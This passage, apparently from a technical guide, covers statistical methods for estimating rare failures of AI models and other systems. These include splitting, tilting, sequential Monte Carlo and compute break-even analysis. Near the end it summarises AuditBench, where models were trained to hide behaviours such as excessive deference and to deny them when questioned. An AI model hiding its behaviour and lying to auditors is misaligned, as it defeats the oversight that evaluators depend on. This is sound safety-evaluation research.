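These totals leave out the edits. If each copy needs 20 edits to become independent of its original, eight rounds of editing 8,100 copies add about 1.3 million edits. An edit that rewrites half the rollout on average takes half the computation of a new rollout, so the total is equivalent to about 660,000 rollouts. That is nine times the ideal figure, but still about 150,000 times less than random sampling needs. The number of edits a copy needs is hard to know in advance, and some copies never become independent.

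### Varying a piece of text

Swapping one word in the middle of a text can make everything after it improbable. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses transition path sampling, a method from physics. The program cuts a completion at a random point, keeps the text before the cut, and has the model generate the rest again.

In multilevel splitting, the program would accept the new version if its score is still above the threshold. It doesn't need the token probabilities because the model under test writes each new ending, so endings already appear in the right proportions and their probabilities cancel out of the acceptance rule. If completions vary in length, the program corrects for this by accepting a longer version that passes the threshold only with probability equal to the old length divided by the new one.

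The weakness of this kind of edit is that it rarely changes the opening. In a 100-token completion, only about one cut in ten affects any of the first ten tokens, and such a cut also discards nearly all the text that produced the high score. After eight levels, each reached with probability one in ten, a completion rewritten from the beginning has a one-in-100-million chance of reaching the threshold. Most accepted edits therefore change only the ending.

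### Children's stories that are hard to read

Dorman and colleagues tested their approach on TinyStories-8M, a model with 8 million parameters that learned from simple children's stories. It wrote 100 tokens after a fixed opening about an animal in a forest. One score was the log-probability of the completion. The other was the automated readability index,

$$4.71\times\frac{\text{characters}}{\text{words}} + 0.5\times\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 21.43,$$

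which estimates the age a reader needs to be. A value of 1 corresponds to ages five to six and 14 to a university student, so a high value is a failure for a model meant to write for children.

Instead of hard thresholds, the team used tilted distributions, which make high scores gradually more likely:

$$p_\lambda(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{\lambda s(y)}}{Z_\lambda}.$$

Here λ is the strength of the tilt and $Z_\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The program always accepted an edit that raised the score, and accepted one that lowered it by d with probability $e^{-\lambda d}$. It strengthened the tilt in ten stages, with 40,000 edits per stage in each chain, and used negative values of λ to explore low scores.

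Each tilt gives a distorted sample of one range of scores. To combine the samples, the program gives every completion the weight

$$w(y) = \frac{1}{\sum_j \alpha_j\, e^{\lambda_j s(y)}/Z_j},$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the share of all samples that came from tilt j. This is an importance weight with the mixture of all the tilts as the proposal. Nobody knows the $Z_j$ beforehand, but each is the average of $e^{\lambda_j s}$ under the original model, which the weighted samples can estimate. The program looks for values that agree with the weights they produce. This works only if neighbouring tilts produce some of the same scores. Otherwise the samples don't determine how large one range is relative to the next.

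The team compared about eight million completions, most of them partial rewrites, with 4.2 million ordinary ones. Each set took roughly 400 million tokens. Random sampling found almost no readability scores beyond the range of the training stories, while the tilted samples went well beyond it, to probability densities orders of magnitude lower. Doubling the number of edits changed some estimates for the most extreme scores by almost their full value, so those estimates are probably accurate only to the nearest power of ten.

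The extreme completions were repetitive nonsense rather than university-level prose. One featured a friend named "Trurururu" and then repeated "ru" more than 50 times. The readability formula counts characters per word, so one very long nonsense word scores as very hard reading. The model also gave such text a fairly high probability, because each repetition makes the next more likely. Chains with a strong tilt often got stuck on this kind of text, since nearly any edit would have lowered the score.

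### A test against known probabilities

Dorman and colleagues had no independent values for the far tail. Yang and colleagues later tested the method on events with known probabilities, namely the appearance of each of five tokens in ten tokens of GPT-2 Small output. As the score, they used the surrogate from their own method, Iterative Unalignment. The table compares the two methods on all five tokens.

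| Token | True μ | Share of tilted samples with the token | Estimate from tilting | Estimate from Iterative Unalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "mere" | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| "atten" | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| "iminary" | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 0 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| "sembly" | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 | 0 | 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| "soDeliveryDate" | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 0 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ |

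There were no hits in 128,000 tilted samples for the three tokens with μ below about 10⁻⁵. Yang and colleagues warn that chains like these can pass the usual convergence check. The check tests whether separate chains agree with one another, which they do if they have all missed the failure.

This test comes from a paper that proposes a competing method. Tilting got 1.38 times the computing time of one estimate from that method, which seems generous, but the test used the same ten tilts for every token. Even the strongest, λ = 1, makes a completion only 2.7 times as likely when its score rises by 1. The tilted samples contained "mere" just 1.7 times as often as ordinary output and "atten" about six times as often. Stronger tilts might have reached the rarer tokens, or might have got stuck as they did on the children's stories.

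Isolated failures are still likely to be hard to reach. Suppose all the surviving completions begin with opening A, but the failure can happen only after opening B. To switch from A to B, an edit must cut within the first 5 of 100 tokens, draw opening B (probability 0.001), and then draw an ending that reaches the current threshold at the first attempt (also probability 0.001). Only one edit in 20 million does all three. The switch can't happen through a series of small improvements, because completions that begin with B and have an ordinary ending score below the threshold.

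### Moving through activations instead of text

A network's activations can change smoothly, which makes small edits easier. Parulekar and Liu use this property in Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), which they apply to Wu and Hilton's task of estimating how often random inputs make a small model choose a particular token. Each rollout is an activation vector rather than a text, made up of the 512 numbers from which the model computes its final logits. The score is the target token's logit minus the highest other logit, so the model chooses the target when the score is above zero.

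The program first records 65,536 vectors from ordinary inputs, rescales them and fits a probability distribution π to them. Each edit then changes a vector z to

$$z' = z + h\,\nabla \ln \pi(z) + \sqrt{2h}\;\xi,$$

where h is the step size and ξ is fresh random noise. The gradient pulls the vector towards typical activations, not towards the failure. The rising thresholds do that, because the program rejects any edit that falls below the current one. A further acceptance test keeps the vectors in the proportions that π requires.

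The team used 2,000 vectors, kept the top 40% at each level and allowed 900 edits per vector per level. An event with probability 10⁻⁹ would take about 23 levels and 41 million edits. Each edit runs only the last step of the network, so it takes far less compute than a full run of the model.

The main rival was Wu and Hilton's older estimator, which recombines recorded vectors. Its overestimates were largest for the rarest tokens. The estimates from GA-AMLS were centred closer to the truth but varied more from token to token. The better method therefore depends on the cost of an underestimate, which Parulekar and Liu set with a number α in their loss function:

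$$\mu^{\alpha-2}\int_{\mu}^{\hat\mu} (t-\mu)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt.$$

The factor in front keeps the penalty for an error of a given ratio about the same however rare the failure is. The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. At α = 1.5, the penalty is about 3.0 whether the estimate is ten times too high or ten times too low. At α = 2, it is 1.4 for the high estimate and 6.7 for the low one.

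Suppose one estimator is ten times too high half the time and ten times too low the other half, while a second is always 30 times too high. The first has the lower average loss at α = 1.5 (3.0 against 7.3), but the second has the lower average loss at α = 2 (2.4 against 4.1). The real results followed this pattern. At α = 1.5, GA-AMLS did better than the older estimator on the one-layer and four-layer models and about the same on the two-layer model, but the older estimator did better at α = 2. A tester should choose α before seeing the results. Parulekar and Liu suggest values of 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risk.

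The averages also combine very different results for different kinds of input. At α = 1.5, GA-AMLS had about a ninth of the older estimator's loss in one case and four times its loss in another. The team traced the worst underestimates to the fitted distribution, which didn't match the extremes of the real activations. The edits can also produce vectors that no input text would create. Checking whether a vector is possible would require finding an input that produces it, which is the problem the method was meant to avoid.

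### Selecting unfinished rollouts

Splitting, as described so far, ranks rollouts after they finish. Sequential Monte Carlo selects among them while they are still running, copying the promising ones and dropping the others. This suits diffusion models well because a partly denoised sample gives a rough idea of the finished one.

Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo*, start with a population of noise vectors and refine them together. At each step, their program pushes every sample along the gradient of a surrogate and updates an importance weight to account for the push. When the effective sample size falls below a set share of the population, it copies samples in proportion to their weights and varies the copies. The surrogate is

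$$r(x) = \ln \Psi\!\left(\frac{s(x)-c}{\delta}\right),$$

where c is the failure threshold, Ψ is the cumulative normal distribution and δ sets how gradual the transition is. Unlike the failure indicator, r has a slope well below the threshold. During refinement, the program applies a smoothed version of it to the model's current guess at the finished sample and increases its influence as the guesses improve.

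The team proved that the estimate is unbiased for any choice of surrogate, provided the steps that vary the copies are exact. A bad surrogate then increases only the variance, but the estimate from a single run can be far too low, as with importance sampling. In practice the steps are approximate, which adds a small bias.

The main test used a climate emulator, a diffusion model that generates monthly weather maps much faster than a physical simulation. The rare event was an extremely hot and dry July in the Pacific Northwest. The same calculation applies to rare failures, though this event is not a fault in the emulator. About ten million ordinary samples supplied the reference values.

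| Reference probability | Average estimate divided by reference | Relative error of one run | Speed-up over random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10⁻³ | 0.97 | 7% | 9 times |
| 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.99 | 11% | 47 times |
| 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.04 | 8% | 1,413 times |

Each run used 1,024 samples. The speed-ups account for the extra computation that steering requires. By these figures, each steered sample took seven or eight times as much computation as an ordinary one. The relative error hardly changed as the event became rarer, so the advantage over random sampling grew. But random sampling can still estimate the probability of a one-in-70,000 event, and the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work at one in a billion. Temperature and humidity are also unusually good scores, since both vary smoothly and define the event directly.

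This approach has worked less well on text. Yang and colleagues tried a form of sequential Monte Carlo on ten token events with probabilities between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹. They scored each unfinished text by generating 20 short continuations and averaging the target token's log-probability. On average, the method was 0.87 times as efficient as random sampling. Repeated copying had filled the population with descendants of a few high-scoring openings.

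### The score must rise before the failure

All these methods need a score that rises as a rollout approaches failure. If an AI agent's score is 0 until it deletes important data and 1 afterwards, the first level has probability μ and the method reduces to random sampling. Dorman and colleagues suggest replacing a yes-or-no measure of harm with a graded one, such as a count of words that suggest unsafe text. The tester still has to apply the real failure indicator, including to rollouts below each threshold, because some failures will contain none of those words.

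As in a tree search, the score can also lead somewhere else, and the thresholds then keep rising while the failure gets no closer.

### When a run stalls

A run has stalled when the threshold stops rising or no rollout reaches the next one. The quickest check is the share of edits that the program accepts. If it is close to zero, the copies are still near-duplicates, and the tester should use smaller edits or more of them. For text, smaller edits mean cutting nearer the end, and the acceptance rule should include the cut probabilities. Even with a healthy acceptance rate, copies can stay too similar if the edits change only the last few words. It therefore also helps to count how many of the original rollouts still have descendants, because a thousand copies descended from three rollouts carry little more information than those three.

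If the openings have frozen, the program can run several levels or tilts at once and occasionally swap rollouts between them, so that a rollout can drop to a lower level, change its opening and climb again. Dorman and colleagues recommend this but did not test it. They also suggest using models that can rewrite the middle of a text while keeping its end.

The score may be the obstacle. If it is too coarse, so many rollouts can tie that no threshold separates the top tenth, and the only real fix is a finer score. Reading the 20 highest-scoring rollouts will usually show whether their scores come from a trick like "Trurururu". The tester should also check that the decoding settings allow the failure to occur.

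Restarting with a new population is worthwhile, but agreement between runs is weak evidence that the estimate is right, because they can all miss the same route to failure. A better check is to run the whole procedure on a milder version of the failure that is common enough for random sampling to measure, and compare the two estimates.

A stalled run can still give a rough upper bound on μ. If it stops after six levels, each with an estimated one-in-ten chance of being reached from the one before, the estimated chance of reaching the sixth threshold is one in a million. If every failure has to pass that threshold and the edits worked properly, μ is probably no higher than one in a million, but it could be far lower.

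## Choosing between sampling and optimisation at a fixed compute budget

Every alternative to random sampling needs extra compute, for example to calculate gradients, restart the search or train a proposal. This extra compute depends only weakly on how rare the failure is, whereas the compute needed for random sampling grows in proportion to 1/μ. Random sampling therefore takes less compute for common failures, and optimisation takes less for rare ones if it has a useful score to follow. With a few measurements, a tester can estimate the value of μ at which the two need the same amount of compute.

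### The break-even calculation

If running and judging one rollout takes compute c, then by the 3/μ rule, random sampling needs about 3c/μ for a 95% chance of finding at least one failure.

A search makes repeated attempts, each from a new random start. One attempt takes T steps at a cost of g each, plus checks on the result that cost v. If a share q of attempts ends in a confirmed failure, and q is small, a 95% chance of success takes about 3/q attempts. There may also be a one-off set-up cost F, for example to train a surrogate. The search is cheaper when

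$$F + \frac{3(Tg+v)}{q} < \frac{3c}{\mu},$$

so the break-even point is

$$\mu^* = \frac{3c}{F + 3(Tg+v)/q}.$$

Suppose each attempt takes 50 gradient steps. Beyer and colleagues count about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token for a language model's forward pass and four for its backward pass, so a gradient step takes about 3c of compute. If the checks take another 10c, an attempt takes 160c. If one attempt in ten succeeds, a likely hit takes 4,800c, and the break-even μ is one in 1,600. Adding 60,000c for set-up raises the total to 64,800c and lowers the break-even μ to about one in 22,000.

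| μ | Random sampling (rollouts) | Search with set-up (equivalent rollouts) |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 64,800 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 64,800 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 64,800 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 64,800 |

The last column assumes that q stays the same as failures get rarer, which is roughly true when the score rises steadily towards the failure. A failure six standard deviations out is 32,000 times rarer than one four standard deviations out, but a gradient search needs only 50% more steps to reach it. If the surrogate is unrelated to the failure, each step is no more likely to hit it than a random draw. Then q is about Tμ, and the search uses 3.2 times as much compute as random sampling at every μ.

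The value of q should count only confirmed failures. In the SAGE experiments on image models, the baseline's success rate was about five times higher when scored by the automatic judge than by people, so a tester who relied on the judge's figure would have needed about five times as much compute as expected to find a real failure.

The cost of human reading can also change the comparison. Suppose paying someone to read one flagged output costs as much as running 1,000 rollouts, and the judge wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000. At μ = 10⁻⁶, three million random rollouts produce about 300 false alarms, and reading them adds 10% to the cost of sampling. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000, reading the false alarms doubles the cost.

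Most testers have many prompts to cover, so it matters whether the set-up is done once or repeated for every prompt. With a budget of a million rollouts, the search in the example could cover about 196 prompts if one set-up served them all, but only 15 if each prompt needed its own. Random sampling with the same budget could give each of the 196 prompts about 5,100 rollouts, enough to find failures with μ above roughly 6 × 10⁻⁴.

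Testing for several kinds of failure has the opposite effect. A tester can check one set of random rollouts for ten kinds of failure, but a search usually has to start again for each kind. Ten searches at 64,800c would use 648,000c, which moves the break-even point to about one in 216,000.

All this computation should be measured in processor time or money, because one step of a guided method can take much more of either than an ordinary rollout. In the climate experiments by Subedi and colleagues, an ordinary sample took 0.151 seconds. A guided one took 4.7 times as long when the score treated each variable separately and 7.7 times as long when it accounted for correlations between them. Memory can also be a limit, because gradient search through a diffusion model has to store or recompute the whole generation process, as Schweiger, Cremers and Ram (2026) point out in *Trust-Region Noise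 Search for Black-Box Alignment of Diffusion and Flow Models*. A processor may then fit fewer runs at once, while random sampling can fill it with independent rollouts.

### The costs of Iterative Unalignment

Yang and colleagues published enough timing data to find a break-even point for Iterative Unalignment, their method of training an altered model as a proposal. With ten-token outputs from GPT-2 Small, the 38,400 training rollouts for a single-token failure took 213 seconds, long enough to draw about 46,000 ordinary rollouts on the same processor. Gradients accounted for little of this time, since generating and weighting the text would take about 196 of the 213 seconds at the measured speed of a proposal rollout.

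The tests on three-token failures cover both sides of the break-even point. The following gains compare the method with random sampling when 95% of estimates must fall within a factor of ten of the true μ. A gain below 1 means random sampling needed less compute.

| Required order of the tokens | μ | Gain, ignoring training | Gain after all costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 12 | 0.017 |
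| Fixed | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 113 | 0.42 |
| Fixed | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 388 | 1.4 |
| Fixed | 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,020 | 7.6 |
| Fixed | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,090 | 35 |
| Any | 6.6 × 10⁻³ | 1.8 | 0.007 |
| Any | 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 15 | 0.09 |
| Any | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 39 | 0.23 |
| Any | 8.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 58 | 0.56 |
| Any | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 196 | 11 |

Random sampling needed about 3/μ rollouts in every row. Dividing that number by the gain, with all compute included, gives the total compute for Iterative Unalignment, which was always equivalent to about 66,000 to 71,000 ordinary rollouts. Nearly all of it went to training. The break-even μ was therefore about 3/68,000, or one in 23,000.

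Optimisation gained less on failures that allowed the tokens in any order, mainly because random sampling found them more easily. With the same three tokens, allowing any order made the rarest failure three times as common, so random sampling needed a third of the compute and there was less to save. These failures also needed more rollouts after training, but those rollouts were a small part of the total compute. For much rarer failures, the compute spent on training becomes unimportant. On single-token failures with μ between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the average gain, counting all compute, was about 1,750 times for 10-token outputs and 949 times for 50-token outputs.

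The threshold of one in 23,000 is specific to ten tokens from a small model, with a surrogate that fits the failure closely and a fixed training schedule of 300 steps. A larger model or a poorer surrogate could need more training, and a team that had to try several surrogates would have to spend compute on each. The figure also leaves out the researchers' time.

The threshold also applies only to estimating μ, not to finding a first failure. With random sampling, 3/μ rollouts are enough for both tasks at this level of accuracy. They have a 95% chance of including a failure, and even a single failure gives an estimate of μ/3, which is within a factor of ten. Iterative Unalignment takes more compute to estimate μ than to find one failure, because a usable estimate needs a proposal that covers all the likely routes to failure, while a search for one example can stop at the first failure that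 appears during training. If that failure appeared a tenth of the way through, the break-even μ for discovery would be about ten times higher, or one in 2,300.

A trained proposal can also generate more examples with little compute. For five single-token failures, 17% to 62% of rollouts from the trained proposals failed. The rarest failure had μ = 1.4 × 10⁻⁸, so random sampling would need about 70 million rollouts per example, while the proposal needed about four.

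### Break-even points in software testing

Software testers have debated the same trade-off for much longer. Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, compared random tests with an idealised systematic method that never tests the same kind of behaviour twice. The systematic method has to analyse the program first, so each of its tests takes longer. To cover a share x of the program's inputs sooner than random testing, each systematic test can take at most

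$$\frac{1}{e\,x(1-x)}$$

times as long as a random one, where e is about 2.718. For x = 0.9 the limit is 4.1, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic one must take less than 41. In simulations, systematic testing often had to be much faster than this to keep its advantage. The exception was a program with a few huge classes of input and a great many tiny ones, where it could afford to be slower. Rare failures resemble that case, since random tests keep returning to the common behaviour.

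*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) reports measurements comparing random sampling with a method that uses a logic solver to settle whole regions of a program's inputs at once. The crossover was at a failure probability of about 10⁻², above which sampling was more efficient because the solver used more compute than it saved. This threshold is more than 200 times the break-even μ for Iterative Unalignment. The solver works on ordinary program code, though, so it offers little help with a large neural network.

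### Searching over inputs instead of noise

Compute requirements look different when a search changes the input and leaves the random draws to chance. In Beyer and colleagues' study of such searches on language models, one optimisation step used 35 to 392 times as much compute as sampling one more answer. The most efficient allocations used 100 to 200 sampled answers just to match the usual single-answer results, and close to the maximum of 500 when the target was more ambitious. Because these figures come from searches over inputs, they cannot be used in a break-even calculation for searches over noise, but they show that a search can waste compute by drawing too few samples.

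A predictor that needs little compute can shift the balance towards searching. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind, 2018) demonstrated this early on with two simulated agents. One drove a car around randomly shaped tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a humanoid body that started in a random pose and had to stay standing. The researchers could choose the track or the starting pose, but not the random events during a run.

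Across five trained versions of each agent, the median driving agent failed about once in 1,000 random test runs and the median humanoid once in 110,000. A 95% chance of seeing the humanoid fall therefore required about 330,000 runs, more than the roughly 275,000 used to train it. A developer who used as many runs for testing as for training could have seen no falls and concluded that the humanoid never fell. For the driving agent, finding a failure took much less compute than training.

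The team's solution was to train a neural network to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions. The finished humanoid failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so they used runs already recorded during the agent's training, when earlier versions fell more often. The network also took the agent's stage of training as an input, so that its predictions could account for the agent's improvement.

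To look for a failure, the program drew 10,000 ordinary starting poses, ran the predictor on all of them and simulated only the one with the highest predicted risk. If the humanoid stayed up, the program drew another 10,000. This is best-of-N sampling with a score available before the rollout starts. The median number of simulator runs needed to find a failure was 33 with batches of 10,000 poses and 173 with batches of 1,000.

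| Agent | Random runs per failure | Guided runs per failure | Random time | Guided time, including predictor training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 2.7 hours | 6 minutes |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 77 hours | 76 minutes |

The guided method needed about 200 times fewer runs for driving and over 3,000 times fewer for the humanoid, but it was only 27 and 61 times faster once the time to train the predictor was included. In 76 minutes, the team could have run about 1,800 random humanoid tests, so training the predictor would not have been worthwhile if the humanoid had failed more than roughly once in 1,800 runs. For driving, the threshold is about one failure in 38 runs. Both figures assume that recorded training runs are already available, which may not be true for a tester who receives a finished agent from another company.

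Guided runs helped much less with estimating the failure probability than with finding a failure. Getting the estimate within a factor of three 95% of the time took 750 guided runs instead of 11,000 for the driving agent, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid, which is about 15 and 34 times fewer. The estimate has to include starting conditions with fairly low predicted risk, whereas a search can ignore them.

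The predictor relies on finished agents failing in similar ways to their weaker predecessors. Uesato and colleagues also tried simply rerunning the exact starting conditions that had caused failures during training. This method found a humanoid failure after a median of 10,000 runs, but for one of the five humanoid agents, none of the old conditions caused a fall. It found no failures for the driving agents, because few of the old tracks belonged to the test distribution and none of those caused a crash. A learned predictor can generalise to new conditions, but it could still miss a problem that appeared only late in training.

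*DreamTest* (2026) extends the idea by using a learned model of the environment to screen scenarios, then running the real simulator only on those the model predicts will fail. Across its tests, it confirmed a first failure after a median of 1.5 to 12.5 simulator runs. Rival predictors took between 1 and 48, and some found no failure within 50. Training the models takes a lot of compute, but a tester can reuse them across many test campaigns.

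Even when μ is unknown, comparing methods at the same number of queries can show how much extra compute per query a search can use and still be worthwhile. *Where World Models Break* (2026) gave three methods 64 queries each to find an input whose failure score exceeded a high threshold, among 12,016 candidates. Random search succeeded in 10.9% of trials, a standard search method in 40.6% and the paper's own method in 54.7%, though the gap between the last two could have been chance. Random search's success rate implies that about 0.18% of the candidates exceeded the threshold. It would therefore need about 440 queries to succeed in 54.7% of trials, so the paper's method is worthwhile only if each of its queries uses less than about seven times the compute of a random one.

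### What each method returns

Suppose 80% of a system's failures come from a sensor fault, 19% from a timing error and 1% from an unusual interaction between two components. A hundred failures found by random sampling would include about 80 sensor faults, 19 timing errors and one interaction failure. A gradient-based search might return a hundred interaction failures because the score rises most steeply towards them. Fixing the interaction would remove only 1% of the system's failures.

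Random sampling shows a developer what to fix first, but it is slow to reveal unusual causes. It takes 300/μ rollouts to have a 95% chance of seeing the third kind. Optimisation returns extreme cases, which are sometimes the ones that matter. For example, if the strange interaction is the only one of the three that could kill someone, the search has found the most important problem.

Counting successful attempts can make a search look more productive than it is. If 50 successful attempts find slight variations of one failure, 49 of them may have wasted compute. Random sampling also repeats common failures, but the repeats contribute to the estimate of μ. When the aim is to find different problems, testers should compare methods by the compute used per distinct failure found.

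Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023), in *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, used gradients to sample from the whole distribution of failures rather than to search for a single worst case. Their method needs a differentiable simulator and a measure of the distance to failure. It uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which builds a chain of samples and chooses each move using gradients. The chain moves towards failures but also favours likely disturbances, so it visits many different failures. In tests on a balancing pendulum, a car approaching a pedestrian and a lunar lander, the method used samples more efficiently and covered more of the range of disturbances than methods without gradients.

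A single chain can still get stuck in one failure region. In a simple example from the same paper, the disturbance follows a standard normal distribution and the system fails if the disturbance goes above 5 or below −5. The two regions are equally likely, but a chain that reaches one may never cross to the other. Delecki and colleagues therefore started several chains in different places, ten for the pendulum and 20 for the car. This improves the chance of finding both regions, but if the chains never cross between them, the number that end in each region depends on where they started and is weak evidence of which region is more common. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) addresses the same problem by using a diffusion model to generate varied failures.

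### A decision procedure

A tester with a fixed budget rarely knows μ or q at the start. A reasonable way to proceed is as follows:

1. Draw a pilot sample. Make a rough guess at the total cost of a search, and spend about that much on random sampling first. In the worked example this is 65,000 rollouts. If several fail, random sampling can probably do both jobs and there is no need to build a search. If none fails, μ is probably below the break-even point, and the pilot has at most doubled the cost of the search.
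2. Check the access and the score. Find out whether the model provides gradients, token probabilities or a way to restart from a saved state. Then test the score on a milder failure that is common enough to appear in the pilot. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) proves that shifting samples towards high scores makes failures more common only when failures score higher than other runs. If the score fails this test on the milder failure, a search guided by it is a poor investment.
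3. Choose a method from the table below. Run ten or twenty attempts to measure their cost and success rate, and recalculate the break-even point before spending the rest.
4. Mix the budget. Keep some random sampling going, because it is the only part that can find failures the score misses.
5. Fix a stopping rule before looking at the results.

| What the tester has | To find one failure | To estimate μ |
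|---|---|---|
| No useful score | Random sampling | Random sampling |
| A useful score but no gradients | Tree search, or small changes to promising noise | Multilevel splitting |
| A useful score and gradients through the noise | Gradient search with restarts | Splitting or guided sampling with importance weights |
| A trainable copy of a language model, its token probabilities and a surrogate | A trained proposal | Importance sampling from that proposal |

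The best split between random sampling and search depends on how much the tester trusts the score. Schweiger and colleagues use about 20% of their budget on random noise vectors, then make small changes to the best ones found so far. They increase the size of the changes around a vector when they find improvements and reduce it when they don't. The 20% share worked well across several tasks, but those tasks involved improving images and molecules, and a tester may want a larger share when missing a failure would have serious consequences. With a budget of a million rollouts, a 20% share would give a 95% chance of finding any failure with μ above 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, including kinds that the score ignores.

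Uesato and colleagues suggest running random sampling and the guided estimator side by side with equal budgets. If random sampling finds several failures, the tester uses its estimate, and otherwise uses the guided one. This takes at most twice as much compute as random sampling alone. Böhme and Paul instead start with random tests, which find new errors quickly at first and then slow down, and switch to systematic tests when those should find more errors per second. In 24,000 simulations, this combined method did about as well as the better of the two methods or beat it.

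When to stop searching depends on the goal. Someone who wants one example can stop at the first confirmed failure. If the search hasn't found one, it should end once it has used 3c/μ of compute, where μ is the smallest value that matters, because random sampling would probably have found a failure with the same compute.

Stopping at the first failure is a bad way to estimate μ. If the first failure comes on rollout n, the obvious estimate is 1/n, but a lucky early failure makes this far too high. Its average is

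$$\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}\ln\frac{1}{\mu},$$

which is nearly 14 times the true value when μ is one in a million. The simplest remedy is to fix the number of rollouts in advance and finish them all. Alternatively, the tester can continue until the k-th failure, for some k of at least two chosen beforehand, and use (k − 1)/(n − 1), where n is the total number of rollouts. That estimate is unbiased.

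## What follows when a search finds no failure

If N random rollouts produce no failures, the 3/N rule still gives an upper bound on the failure probability μ. If an optimiser, such as a gradient search or a tree search, finds no failures, the tester can conclude very little without knowing how often that search finds failures that do exist.

### Two kinds of empty result

If N = 300,000 random rollouts produce no failure, the failure probability μ is below 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, provided the judge detects every failure. If the judge detects only a share t of failures, the limit rises to 3/(Nt), which is 1.1 in 100,000 for a judge that detects 90%. The limit covers only failures the judge can detect, at the decoding settings and output length used in the test.

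The choice of inputs matters just as much. A million rollouts might be 1,000 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. If none fails, the average μ over those prompts is below three in a million. But if one prompt in 1,000 in real traffic is of a dangerous type, there is a 37% chance that the test included no prompt of that type. The test shows only that prompts that routinely produce failures make up less than about 0.3% of real traffic.

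An optimiser chooses its rollouts instead of drawing them at random, so their number doesn't put an upper bound on μ. Suppose 200 gradient searches of 50 steps each all end without a failure. They have produced 10,000 outputs, but μ could still be far above 3/10,000, because the score may have led every search away from the failures, or each search may have stopped at a local peak, where every small change lowers the score. Only the 200 starting points were random draws. If the tester checked those too and found no failures, they put an upper bound of 1.5% on μ, which is too loose to be of much use.

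### Planting a failure to test the search

A tester can check whether an empty search is informative by running the same search on a copy of the system that is known to fail. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) built such a test for image classifiers in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. Developers had published 13 defences meant to stop tiny changes to an image from causing wrong answers, and had supported them with searches that found few changes that did. These searches varied the input instead of the random draws, but the same test works for both.

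The team replaced only the last layer of each network. They trained the new layer to separate slightly altered copies of an image from copies altered by the maximum allowed amount, and used only images for which it separated the two groups perfectly. Every modified classifier therefore had at least one failure within the search's allowed range. The team then ran the developers' own search on each modified classifier.

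For 11 of the 13 defences, the search found the planted failures less than 95% of the time, which the team counted as failing the test. One search found them only 4% of the time because of a bug that let part of the network keep changing during the search. After the bug was fixed and the number of steps was raised from 20 to 75, it found all of them. On the original classifier, the repaired search cut accuracy on altered images from the published 60% to 1% or less.

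A planted failure can be too easy to find, so Zimmermann and colleagues also gave random sampling about as many tries as the search. For one defence, random sampling found the planted failure more than 75% of the time, so passing the test meant little. They recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and easing it until the search almost always succeeds. If random sampling does about as well at that difficulty, the search is probably poor. Even a fair test can pass a flawed evaluation. In one case, the developers' search was sound, but they aimed it at the wrong target when they ran it on the real classifier.

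The recovery rate, R, is the share of planted failures that the search finds. If the tester believed beforehand that a failure of the planted kind existed with probability π, the probability after an empty search is

$$\frac{\pi(1-R)}{\pi(1-R) + 1 - \pi}.$$

Suppose the probability that a failure exists is 50% before the search. If the search finds nothing, that probability falls to 49% when R, the share of planted failures the search finds, is 4%, and to about 5% when R is 95%. This calculation assumes that a real failure would be as easy to find as the planted ones. R is also uncertain. A search that finds 20 out of 20 planted failures could still miss up to 14% of them in the long run, at 95% confidence.

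In a simulator, a tester can plant a failure by making one chosen sequence of disturbances cause a crash, which also fixes the failure's μ. With a language model, the simplest substitute is a harmless event whose small probability is already known from a huge random sample, such as the unusual tokens that Yang and colleagues used. Training a bad behaviour into a copy of the model is more realistic, but the recovery rate then depends heavily on the training.

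In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users, and to deny it when asked. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. Using only ordinary chat, the agent made a correct guess in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. With that tool, the agent succeeded in over 80% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less on models that had learned the behaviour from example conversations, and hardly at all when those models had also received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing.

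A single recovery rate of 58% would hide that difference. Several of the behaviours also appeared in ordinary answers, so none of these rates would apply to a failure that happens once in a million runs. A tester should plant several kinds of failure in different ways, with μ close to the smallest value that matters.

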